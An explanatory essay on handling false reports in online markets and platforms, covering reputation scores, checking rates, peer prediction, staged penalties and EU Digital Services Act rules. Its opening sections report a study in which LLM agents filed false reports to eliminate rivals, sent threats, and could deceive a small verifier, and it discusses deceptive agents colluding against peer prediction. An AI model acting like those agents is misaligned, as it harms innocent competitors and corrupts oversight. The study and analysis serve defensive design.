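Half of the agents in each run were bad. In some runs, the researchers made them bad by fine-tuning (further training) a model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which involved the three environments or reporting. The good agents received the same amount of training on sound advice and secure code. In other runs, the researchers instead instructed the bad agents to win by any means. Some of these instructions also hinted that agents could use the rules to get rid of rivals, or told them outright to misuse reports.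 Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated each setting with eight random seeds.

At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In marketing and chatbot competition, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents did, and the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. One bad agent reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few sent messages that threatened rivals or asked other agents to report them. The researchers saw the same pattern with a model from a different developer.

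An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, decided which agents had broken a rule, and a report counted as false if the judge had not flagged its target. The judge was somewhat lenient. When Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a more expensive judge on a sample of transcripts, the expensive one found violations by 28% of the chatbot agents that GPT-5-mini had cleared, so some of the "false" reports were probably true. But GPT-5-mini assessed the reports from both good and bad agents, so leniency alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

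### Why bad agents reported accurately in fishing

In fishing, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A fishing agent has a particular reason to report an agent that overfishes, because overfishing threatens everyone's future catch. A marketing agent, by contrast, gains when any competitor disappears, whether or not that competitor broke a rule.

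In the sample of transcripts, GPT-5-mini flagged 55% of fishing agents and 56% of chatbot agents for violations. Random accusations would have been right about equally often in both groups, so a higher base rate of violations doesn't explain the contrast with the chatbots. Part of the reason may be that every fishing agent sees how much all the others caught.

However, self-interest is not a reliable safeguard, because removing a restrained fishing agent also leaves more fish for the rest. The agents told to win at all costs filed far more false reports in fishing than the fine-tuned agents did, and got so many agents removed that the runs were effectively over within three rounds.

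### Five rules for acting on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules.

| Rule | What the platform does |
|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | It removes the target immediately. |
| Check first | A small AI verifier examines the target's recent actions. The platform removes the target if the verifier finds a clear violation. |
| Remove failed reporters | It checks first, and removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. |
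| Weight by reputation | It adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and calls the verifier only when the score reaches a threshold. |
| Escalating penalties | It weights by reputation, but each further false report costs the reporter more. |

The last two rules calculate reputation as

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + penalty),

where v is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier has upheld. The constants α and β set the starting point. Ye and Steinhardt chose α = 2 and β = 1, which treats a new agent as if it had already filed two correct reports and one false one. Its reputation is therefore 2/3.

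If f is the number of rejected reports, the penalty in the ordinary reputation rule is just f, so a false report counts as much as a correct one. A stricter version multiplies it by a constant k, giving k × f. The escalating rule charges k for the first false report, 2k for the second, 3k for the third and so on, which adds up to

penalty = k × f(f + 1) / 2.

The table shows the effect with k = 3.

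| Record | Symmetric (f) | Fixed (3f) | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 correct, 1 false | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 correct, 3 false | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 30 correct, 30 false | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The threshold for calling the verifier is also 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. If the reports come from agents with a reputation of 0.21, it takes four, because three add up to only 0.63 and four to 0.84. Reputation therefore determines which accusations are checked, but the verifier still determines whether the target broke a rule. After each check, the platform updates the reputation of everyone who contributed and resets the target's suspicion score to zero.

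### Reputation laundering

Under the symmetric rule, an agent can keep a good reputation while filing false reports if it also files enough correct ones. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. Two correct reports make up for each false one, so a third of an agent's reports can be false without its reputation falling below the starting value.

Under the escalating rule, each false report takes more correct ones to offset than the last. An agent needs 6 correct reports to make up for its first false one, 12 more for the second and 18 more for the third. An agent that files 300 reports and wants to keep its reputation at or above 2/3 can include 100 false ones under the symmetric rule, 42 under the fixed penalty and only 9 under the escalating one. It does best by filing all its correct reports first, so that its reputation is already high when it starts filing false ones.

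The escalating rule also penalizes honest reporters who are occasionally wrong. An honest agent that is right nine times out of ten has a reputation of 0.73 after 10 reports, 0.67 after 20 and 0.36 after 100, by which point the symmetric rule would have raised it to 0.89. With any constant error rate above zero, the escalating score eventually approaches zero. A run of 15 rounds is probably too short to reveal this problem, but a platform that operates for years would gradually come to disregard its most active reporters. It could let old mistakes expire, but that would also let launderers tell new lies as their old ones expired.

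### Which rule worked best

A good rule removes rule-breakers faster than innocent agents. Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of each group removed by each round, plotted one share against the other, and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removals would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher scores are better. The best score in each row is in bold.

| Environment and bad agents | Remove everyone | Check first | Remove failed reporters | Reputation | Escalating |
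|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
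| Chatbot, hint to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, hint to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

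The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. Removing failed reporters came first in five settings, one more than the escalating rule did, but all five involved agents that the researchers had encouraged to misuse reports. Such agents lie so often that they are quickly removed.

Removing reporters whose reports the verifier rejected scored 0.72 against the fine-tuned chatbots, worse than removing agents at random. This rule treats an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie, and it punishes reporters for the verifier's mistakes. If a verifier wrongly rejects one true report in ten, an honest agent that files seven true reports has about a 52% chance of being removed. Under the escalating rule, a false report only makes the platform less likely to act on that reporter's later accusations, so a liar stays in the market until another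 agent reports it for breaking a rule.

Reputation can also save the verifier time, because the platform doesn't have to check every report. In 8 of the 12 settings, the escalating rule used less of the verifier's time than checking every report, but in one of the other four it used 71% more.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. When Ye and Steinhardt varied k for the chatbots told to win, using four seeds, the escalating rule scored 4.43 with k = 1, 3.13 with k = 3, 6.61 with k = 5 and 3.64 with k = 7. They attribute the peak at k = 5 to random variation between runs. The k = 3 setting, which scored 3.13 here, scored 3.93 in the main table. So the evidence that the escalating rule avoids disasters is stronger than the evidence for its exact rank in any row.

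### What the agents did not know

The instructions told agents that a report might get its target banned, but the agents never saw whose reports the platform had checked or what reputation anyone had. They had little chance to learn that lying would hurt them, or to work out how to launder a reputation. The results therefore show how well the rules filter out naive liars, but not whether the rules deter lying or how well they would work against an agent that understood the formula.

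The worlds were also simple. Every agent was either good or bad, whereas a real company's agent might behave well for months and lie only about its largest competitor. The population was fixed, so no agent could join or come back under another name, and the only penalty was permanent removal.

The verifier was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that Ye and Steinhardt chose because it is cheap to run. It saw the target's visible actions and the reporter's stated reason. No agent was trying to manipulate it, though Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary might. A small verifier may be easier to deceive. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that language models asked to judge answers did worse than guessing when the models trying to deceive them were 5 to 20 times their size. The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's study had over 100 times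 as many parameters as the verifier. But Qiu and colleagues used exam-style questions, and checking a post against a written list of rules may be easier than spotting an error in a persuasive answer to a physics problem.

### A newcomer with one vital report

Suppose an agent joins the market, trades once, discovers a serious fraud and reports it. The agent has no record, but under Ye and Steinhardt's settings its first report still triggers a check, because a new agent's reputation equals the threshold.

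But this generous starting score would let an attacker who opened 400 new accounts trigger 400 checks, enough to overwhelm the reviewers in the earlier flooding example. A liar with a ruined record could also start again under a new name. If the company instead started newcomers at 1/3, the attacker would need twice as many accounts to trigger the same number of checks. But the newcomer's report of fraud would then wait until someone else accused the same target, and if the newcomer was the only victim, nobody would read it.

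The company can depend less on the reporter when the report points to evidence the company can check. If a newcomer gives the number of a forbidden transaction, the company can look it up without having to trust the newcomer. Reputation matters more when the accusation is one agent's word against another's, and newcomers are at their greatest disadvantage in those cases.

### Trust saved up for one lie

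A patient attacker might report minor violations accurately for months and then falsely accuse its main rival. How much this achieves depends on what a good reputation lets an agent do. In Ye and Steinhardt's rules, a reputation above 2/3 has almost no extra value, because one report from a new agent already triggers a check and nobody can skip the check. The months of accurate reports therefore gain the attacker little unless it can also fool the verifier.

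A company should use a reporter's good record to decide whom to hear first, but still verify the accusation before it imposes a penalty. Suppose that, to save money, it instead suspended any target accused by a reporter with a reputation of at least 0.9. With the starting values above, an attacker could reach 0.9 with seven correct reports, which it could manufacture by reporting violations committed by its own spare accounts. It could then get an innocent target suspended with one false accusation. Once the lie was discovered, the escalating rule would lower the attacker's reputation to 0.69, which is still higher than a newcomer's, because the rule works against repeated lies but does little about the first one.

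### A verifier with a blind spot

A reporter's reputation measures how often the verifier agreed with them. If the verifier consistently misses one kind of violation, people who correctly report it will look unreliable.

This could happen with a verifier whose error rates resemble those of OpenAI's image classifier, which was more likely to miss abuse images tagged as Black. If one person filed ten true reports about Black children and another filed ten about other children, the verifier might uphold six of the first person's reports and nine of the second's. Under the escalating rule, the first reporter's reputation would be 0.21 and the second's 0.73. The platform would then start ignoring the first reporter, so it would check fewer reports about the children whose abuse its verifier was already more likely to miss.

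X's filter for unhelpful raters is circular in the same way, because it compares raters with verdicts they helped produce. Muller, Liu and Zhang argue in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations* that a related practice, giving claims less weight because they differ from what the system expected, introduces confirmation bias. A true report of something unprecedented is both surprising and valuable, and a verifier that rejects it for being surprising also damages the reporter's record.

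The escalating penalty makes a verifier's blind spot more harmful, because wrongful rejections add to the reporter's penalty just as the reporter's own mistakes do. The platform can limit this by having a different reviewer recheck some rejected reports, and by correcting the reporter's record when the verifier was wrong. It could also keep separate scores for different kinds of violation, so that a reporter who is often rejected on one subject can still be taken seriously on another, though each score would then be based on less evidence.

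### Putting a ceiling on the damage

A platform can also limit how much harm any account can do, without deciding who is honest. Resnick and Sami describe one such method, the influence limiter, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. They designed it for recommender systems, which use people's ratings to predict what someone else will like. Businesses have a motive to manipulate these systems, and a side market had sprung up for high ratings on the article site Digg.

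The influence limiter works by keeping a balance for each rater. When someone rates a film, the rating changes the system's prediction of how much another user will like it. If that user later watches the film and rates it too, the system can calculate whether the first rating made the prediction better or worse, and by how much. Improvements add to the rater's balance and errors reduce it. The system then restricts the rater's influence on the next film so that

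largest possible harm ≤ balance + c/n,

where n is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will tolerate.

Suppose c is 1 and n is 100. A new account can do at most 0.01 units of harm, and one that has improved past predictions by 0.5 can do at most 0.51. Even if the second account uses all its influence on one lie, its lifetime net contribution is no worse than −0.01, and 100 such accounts together can do at most 1 unit of net damage. This holds even if there are no honest raters.

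A market could apply the same idea to reports by using the results of later investigations instead of the user's own rating. But a limit on net damage is less reassuring when the people harmed are not the people who benefit. In Resnick and Sami's system, the user who gets one bad film recommendation also got the earlier good ones. An innocent seller who loses an account because of a false report gets nothing from the accuser's 50 accurate reports about other sellers. The market would therefore need a separate limit on the harm from any single report.

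Resnick and Sami acknowledge that their method measures only the immediate effect of a rating, so an attacker could submit ratings that do little harm at the time but mislead the system's later predictions. In a reporting system, a minor accusation might cause no penalty and still make the next one look more credible.

Resnick and Sami prove that this kind of protection always loses some genuine information. An informed newcomer initially looks just like someone guessing at random, so a system that limits the guesser must also ignore some of what the newcomer knows, even when the newcomer's report is vital. The information lost from each genuine rater grows with the logarithm of n/c. If c is 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 roughly doubles the loss. No design can do fundamentally better in the worst case, and a system that had to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts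 would have to ignore everyone.

Christiano's later protocol also limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. Its guarantee covers every group of honest users at the same time, so groups with incompatible preferences can use the same system.

### When nobody can check the claim

All of these methods need someone to find out eventually whether reports were true. Sometimes nobody can, as when two people disagree about what one of them said in an unrecorded private call. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes peer prediction for such cases, which pays each reporter according to how well their report predicts what another reporter says.

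Simply paying people to agree does not ensure honest reports. In Miller and colleagues' example, half of all products are good and half are bad. A buyer has a satisfactory experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones, so 65% of experiences are satisfactory overall. A buyer who has just had an unsatisfactory experience should still give the next buyer a 54% chance of a satisfactory one. If the platform pays for agreement, this buyer earns more on average by falsely reporting a satisfactory experience.

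Under peer prediction, buyers only have to report what happened to them. The platform uses one buyer's report to calculate the probability of each report a second buyer might make. The first buyer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability the platform gave to the report the second buyer actually made. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| First buyer reports | Score if the other reports "satisfactory" | Score if the other reports "unsatisfactory" |
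|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Unsatisfactory | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

For the buyer with the unsatisfactory experience, an honest report has an expected score of

0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78) ≈ −0.69,

while a lie has an expected score of about −0.75. The lie makes the platform too confident that the other buyer will be satisfied, which costs the first buyer heavily when it turns out to be wrong. Honesty is the best policy for each buyer as long as the other one is honest. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone.

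The platform can convert scores into money at a rate high enough to outweigh a reporter's other motives, but this quickly becomes expensive. In the same example, a satisfied buyer who falsely complains loses about 0.065 points on average. If the complaint would win them $1,000 by getting a rival suspended, the platform would have to pay roughly $15,000 per point to offset that gain. An honest buyer's payment would then vary by about $14,000 depending on what one other person said. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to getting people to report carefully than to deterring someone who has a lot to gain from a false report.

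### Reporters who coordinate

Honesty is one equilibrium of peer prediction, but there are others. If every buyer in the example always reports "satisfactory", each scores −0.34, which is higher than the average of about −0.63 when everyone is honest. No buyer gains by changing their report if the others keep doing so, and the platform learns nothing from the reports.

A group that always complains is also stable, because anyone who expects the others to complain does best by complaining too. Each member scores −0.78, which is worse than they would score by being honest, but a group that wants to destroy a competitor may accept the loss.

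Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until all the reports are in, then choosing at random which ones to compare. They also suggest looking for suspicious patterns and asking an outside expert to investigate. Random comparison works if colluders are a small share of the reporters, but it doesn't help if they are nearly everyone who reported a particular target, which could happen when a group picks a victim few other people have noticed.

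Later designs make collusion less profitable but can't eliminate it. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that without outside information, no mechanism can guarantee that honesty earns a higher reward than a consistent swap of labels. If everyone says "guilty" when they mean "innocent" and the reverse, their reports are as consistent with each other as honest ones, so the platform can't tell the difference. The paper's mechanism rewards honesty as much as any swap, and more than any other strategy that all reporters share. It rewards each person for agreeing with others and the whole group for disagreeing, so secret coordination lowers the total reward. A complete swap would take extreme coordination, so it is less worrying than a group that always complains.

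Another approach is to pay each reporter for improving on a running forecast. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) explains that reporters can still agree to repeat the same meaningless number, but they would earn nothing by doing so.

People may not respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) discusses a laboratory experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for peer-prediction payments. The experimenters had explained only the payoffs, not that honesty was a good strategy, and the task took almost no effort. A platform could do better by explaining the scheme, but the result suggests that a complicated payment can encourage people to look for a clever answer when they would otherwise have given an honest one.

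### Peer prediction for AI agents

Qiu and colleagues adapted peer prediction to language models, which can write long answers instead of choosing between two labels. A small model called the expert estimates how likely agent B's answer is, first on its own and then after reading agent A's answer. Agent A's score is the improvement:

log Pr(B's answer, given A's answer) − log Pr(B's answer).

The expert never has to decide which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the agents. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it using scores from an expert with 135 million, which restored most of the model's lost accuracy. Peer prediction also still separated honest from deceptive answers when the agents were more than 100 times the expert's size.

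Collusion remained a problem. In one test with four agents and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive agent scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive agents scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest agents scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The deceptive agents had not agreed on a plan, so agents that coordinated might do better.

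The correlation between an agent's score and its accuracy also varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Deciding whether an advertisement is misleading is probably more like the last two than like mathematics. A company would need to test peer prediction on cases with known answers before using it to score accusations.

Peer prediction can also reward agents for sharing a mistake when they run on the same model. Miller and colleagues warn that a reporter who has extra information about what the next reporter will say may report that instead of their own observation, like an employee who tells the boss what the boss already thinks. Two copies of one model have such information about each other without communicating. If both tend to mistake a long explanation for a sign of guilt, each copy's false report will predict the other's,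 and peer prediction will reward them both. A company could reduce this problem by comparing each agent only with agents that run on different models, to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

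## Checking reports and staging penalties

A company can use reporters' records to choose whose report to open first, but it still has to decide which cases to check, what to do to the target in the meantime, and how to reverse its mistakes. These choices largely determine how much effect a false report can have.

A report can trigger a review or an immediate penalty. On Blizzard's forums, enough reports hide a post before any moderator reads it, so false reports harm the target immediately. If the same reports only moved the post up the moderators' queue, false reports would do no harm unless a moderator made a mistake. But true reports would also have no effect until a moderator reviewed them, so platforms with more reports than their reviewers can handle often let software act on them automatically. People sent Google about 935,000 legal notices about content on Google Maps in the first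 half of 2025, nearly all of them alleging defamation. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), automated systems handled about 617,000 of these with no human involvement.

### How often to check

Suppose a company acts on every report immediately and later checks a random share c of them. A liar gains g from a false report that the company never checks, and loses L if a check exposes the lie. The average result of a false report is

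(1 − c) × g − c × L,

which is positive only while

c < g / (g + L).

If g is 1 and L is 4, a liar gains on average as long as the company checks fewer than 20% of reports. The liar gains an average of 0.5 per false report at a checking rate of 10% and loses an average of 0.5 at 30%.

One checking rate won't suit every report, because some liars have much more to gain. If g is 10 and L is still 4, the company has to check 71% of reports. L also has to be a loss that the liar will really suffer. For the people who sent Google copyright notices under false names, L was close to zero. When L is zero, the company has to check every report.

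The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a lie. If a check exposes a lie only with probability d, the company has to check a share g / (d × (g + L)) of reports. With the original numbers, if checks expose half of the lies in checked reports, the required rate rises from 20% to 40%. If they expose fewer than one in five, lying is worthwhile on average even when the company checks every report. An attacker who plants convincing evidence is trying to lower d, and more checks of the same kind may not help.

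### Honest reporters who are sometimes wrong

Raising L lets the company deter lies with fewer checks. With L at 99, it needs to check only 1% of reports. But a reviewer often can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, so the penalty falls on both. An honest reporter who is wrong with probability e loses c × e × L per report on average. The table shows this loss when e is 10%.

| Penalty for a false report (L) | Lowest checking rate that deters lies | Honest reporter's average loss at that rate | Average loss if the company keeps checking 20% |
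|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.095 | 0.38 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.099 | 1.98 |

An honest bystander usually has less to gain from a report than a cheat has from removing a rival. If a report is worth 0.3 to the bystander and the company keeps checking 20% of reports, a penalty of 19 is enough to deter the bystander from reporting.

If the company instead checks less often as the penalty rises, the average loss hardly changes. But at the highest penalty, that average comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 99. A small trader who could not survive that loss may keep quiet to avoid the risk.

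Witnesses with doubts are the first to stop reporting. With L at 4 and a 20% checking rate, someone who sees a 40% chance of being wrong expects to lose 0.32 by reporting, which is more than the report is worth to them. But a reviewer would want to hear about a 60% chance of a violation, which is 30 times the market's base rate. The company can keep such witnesses reporting by penalising only reports that plainly had no basis, and by warning people before it penalises them.

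### Every report, the highest-scored ones or a random share

Suppose the company that runs the market now receives 200 reports a day, 50 of which are true, and each check takes 15 minutes. It scores the reports by the strength of their evidence, and the 40 highest-scoring reports include 30 of the true ones.

| Reports the company checks | Checks per day | Reviewer time | True reports it confirms | Chance that it checks a low-scored lie |
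|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 200 | 50 hours | 50 | 100% |
| The 40 with the highest scores | 40 | 10 hours | 30 | 0% |
| A random 40 | 40 | 10 hours | 10 | 20% |
| The top 40 and a random fifth of the rest | 72 | 18 hours | 34 | 20% |

Checking all 200 reports would take more than six people working eight-hour days. Checking only the 40 highest-scored reports confirms three times as many true ones as checking a random sample in the same time, but the company never learns which of the other 160 are true. If it acts on those unchecked, a liar can get a false report acted on by keeping its score low. If it ignores them, it leaves 20 true reports unanswered every day and cannot discover that its scoring ranks them too low.

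Random checks find fewer violators, but they deter lies at every score and show what share of all reports is false. The combined approach has both advantages, but it takes eight more hours a day and still leaves 16 true reports unread. Reviewers may also get careless as their queue grows.

### Auditing targets that nobody reported

Checking reports can't show the company how many violations went unreported. To estimate that, it has to audit targets at random, whether or not anyone has flagged them. Nobody with a grudge can influence who is in the sample, and X's solicited ratings have the same advantage. Random audits can also protect witnesses, as garbled interventions do.

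Google does this on two of its services. On YouTube, it takes a random sample of views and has reviewers judge the videos. It estimates that rule-breaking videos, excluding spam, received 0.10% to 0.12% of views in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14% to 0.15% in the second.

On Google Maps, reviewers judged a random sample of users' contributions and found that the automated moderation had made the right decision 88% of the time, but only 76% for Irish and 72% for Maltese. Languages with so few speakers probably produce few complaints, so Google might not have noticed the problem without an audit. Google treated the reviewers' judgement as correct, so the audit can't detect mistakes that the reviewers and the software both make.

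Audits are a slow way to find rare violators. In the original market example, the monitor left 962 agents unflagged, two of which had broken the rules. Auditing 100 of the 962 would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each and have only about a 20% chance of finding either violator. A clean result would not be very reassuring, since even with 27 hidden violators the audit would miss them all about one time in 20. Audits are better at measuring common errors. If a tenth of the company's past penalties were wrong, a random sample of 100 penalties would almost certainly reveal the problem.

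### Does the flag influence the reviewer?

Checking a report protects an innocent target only if the reviewer judges the case independently. The best evidence comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers review one another's edits and can revert (undo) them. Software scores each edit by how likely it is to be damaging and puts a coloured flag on edits that score above certain thresholds. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) compared edits just below and just above these thresholds in 23 language editions. Two edits with almost the same score should be about equally good, so a jump in reverts at the threshold is probably due to the flag.

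The jumps were large. The table gives the estimates for English Wikipedia.

| Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | about 6% | about 17% |
| "Likely damaging" | about 25% | about 47% |
| "Very likely damaging" | about 73% | about 80% |

Near the middle threshold, flags made moderators treat registered editors and people without an account more equally. Moderators reverted 15.5% of unflagged edits by registered editors, compared with 33.5% of those by people without an account. For flagged edits, the shares were 44.5% and 50.2%. Moderators had apparently been giving registered editors the benefit of the doubt. But near the lowest threshold, flags widened the gap between registered editors with and without a profile page. The revert rate rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without one, and only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one.

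TeBlunthuis and colleagues also counted how often a third editor undid a revert, which suggests that the original edit was acceptable. For edits by people without an account, the share of reverts undone fell slightly at the middle threshold, from about 3.1% to 2.8%. It did not change detectably for registered editors without a profile page. So there's no sign that the flags led to many more bad reverts. But the third editor may have seen the same flag, and some mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

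The flag therefore clearly affects what happens to an edit on Wikipedia, but the study can't show whether it affects the moderators' judgement. More of them may simply have opened the flagged edits, which is what the flags are for. Or the flag may have made them more suspicious of edits they would otherwise have accepted, in which case they would repeat some of the software's mistakes.

In the market, the reviewer was supposed to clear nine in ten of the monitor's 20 false flags. If seeing the flag made the reviewer clear only eight in ten, the company would penalise 4 innocent agents instead of 2, and the share of correct penalties would fall from 90% to 82%.

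The company could measure this by giving the same cases to two groups of reviewers and showing the flag to only one. It could also hide the monitor's score and the number of reports until the reviewer reaches a first verdict. Reviewers would still need to know the allegation, because otherwise they would have to search everything the agent had done.

### Penalties in stages

Pausing an agent for an hour needs less evidence than banning it forever. Let p be the probability that the target is guilty, D the harm a measure does to an innocent target, and H the harm it prevents if the target is guilty. The measure does more good than harm on average when

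p × H > (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p > D / (D + H).

Suppose an hour's pause costs an innocent trading agent $1,000 and stops a guilty one from stealing $5,000. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of guilt is above 17%. A permanent ban might cost an innocent agent's owner $1 million and prevent $100,000 more theft than a temporary suspension would, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of guilt is above 91%. About 48% of the market monitor's flags are correct, so a flag alone can justify the pause but not the ban.

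The company could build its procedure around this difference.

| Measure | What the company needs first | How it corrects a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the agent's recent trades | One report | The target has lost nothing |
| Limit its trades for up to 24 hours | A monitor's flag, or a report of a transaction the company can look up | The limit ends by itself unless a reviewer renews it |
| Suspend it for a week | A reviewer's finding, based on records the reporter could not have altered | A different reviewer hears an appeal |
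| Remove it permanently | A second reviewer's agreement, after the owner has seen the evidence and replied | The company keeps the records and can reopen the case |

Starting with mild measures also reduces the gain from lying. If a false report leads to only a brief limit worth 0.25 to the liar, instead of a penalty worth 1, the company can deter lies by checking about 6% of reports rather than 20%.

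A reversible restriction may still do permanent damage, as Allen Polyakov found when TikTok restored his videos too late. If restrictions expire automatically, the target doesn't have to wait for an overloaded reviewer to lift them. The company would also need to cap the number of restrictions it places on any one target based on unverified reports, because otherwise a liar could file a new report each time a restriction expired.

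The hearing matters most when someone has planted evidence, since the owner may have records or context that the reviewers lack. But the owner can reply only to evidence they have seen, and that evidence may reveal who complained. Leaving out the reporter's name won't protect them if only one trading partner could have known about the transaction.

### When waiting does harm

The main objection to staging penalties is that a guilty target can keep doing harm while the company works through the stages. A fraudster can take more money, and an intimate photograph can spread to thousands of people. The careful procedure may also look like indifference to the victim.

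A company is justified in acting on a report immediately when waiting for review would probably allow serious, irreversible harm and the company can undo its own action. Hiding a suspected abuse image for an hour meets these conditions, but sending police to someone's home does not, because an armed visit to an innocent family can't be undone. A person should review the case before police are sent, unless the evidence is strong and even a short delay could lead to a death.

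A slow review does not by itself lower the amount of evidence needed to pause an agent. If a pause costs an innocent agent $1,000 an hour and prevents $5,000 an hour of theft by a guilty one, it is worthwhile when the chance of guilt is above 17%, whether the review takes one hour or ten. But a wrong decision costs ten times as much after ten hours as after one, so a company should assign reviewers to slow cases first.

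Attackers will learn which accusations get the fastest response and make those. The company should therefore check every report it acts on immediately, within hours, even if it checks only a fifth of the others.

### The European Union's rules

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, makes several of these safeguards compulsory for online platforms. Peers (2026) records in *Digital Services Act* that the EU added Reddit to its list of very large platforms in August 2026. It added ChatGPT at the same time, but as a search engine, so the rules for platforms may not cover it.

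Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a decision free of charge, according to the text on Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. People whose reports the platform rejected can also complain. Shim and Jhaver point out that they otherwise have few ways to appeal. In the version from the Council of the European Union, the platform must give reasons for its answer and reverse an unfounded decision "without undue delay". Qualified staff must supervise the answer, so software can't decide alone. But Article 20 only lets users complain after the penalty and does not require a hearing beforehand.

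The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed in about two years. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the very large platforms' own filings, puts the rate at 39.1% for the second half of 2025. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN.

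Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate, but it covers only decisions that someone contested. Google Shopping overturned 71% of the appeals it closed in the first half of 2025, yet these made up less than 0.05% of its automated actions. The true error rate could be well above 0.05%, since many people never appeal, and well below 71%, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Estimating it would require checking a random sample of all its decisions.

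Users can then take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21, whose decision does not bind the platform. Platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes these bodies decided in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard. But users submitted only about one dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided, so these cases were hardly typical. The process also depends on the platform's cooperation. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that one outside body could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes because YouTube sent it none of the content.

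An experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which people played a game that imitated content moderation, supported the idea of outside appeals. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that outside appeals made the platform's decisions more accurate when the outcome was binding and users paid a significant fee that they got back if they won. The fee works like L in the checking formula, because only people with weak complaints expect to lose it.

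The final law kept neither condition. It allows a small fee, but users choose which body hears their case, so bodies that charge are at a disadvantage. Hungary's body charged about €10 until March 2026, and now all eleven are free. Sullivan and colleagues worry that this favours quantity over quality. They work with a group of platforms, which pay for the disputes and would benefit from fewer of them, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet done the necessary research.

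Article 22 creates "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. A national regulator grants the status to applicants that show expertise, independence from platforms and accuracy. Platforms still have to verify that the content is illegal, as Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA* notes. If a flagger sends many inaccurate reports, the platform must tell the regulator, which can suspend the status while it investigates. The regulator has to hear the flagger's side before revoking the status.

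There are more than 70 trusted flaggers, but they sent Google only 28 of the roughly 1.7 million legal notices it received under the Act in the first half of 2025. Some may prefer YouTube's own programme for expert reporters. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes a study that counted 47 voluntary schemes, including YouTube's.

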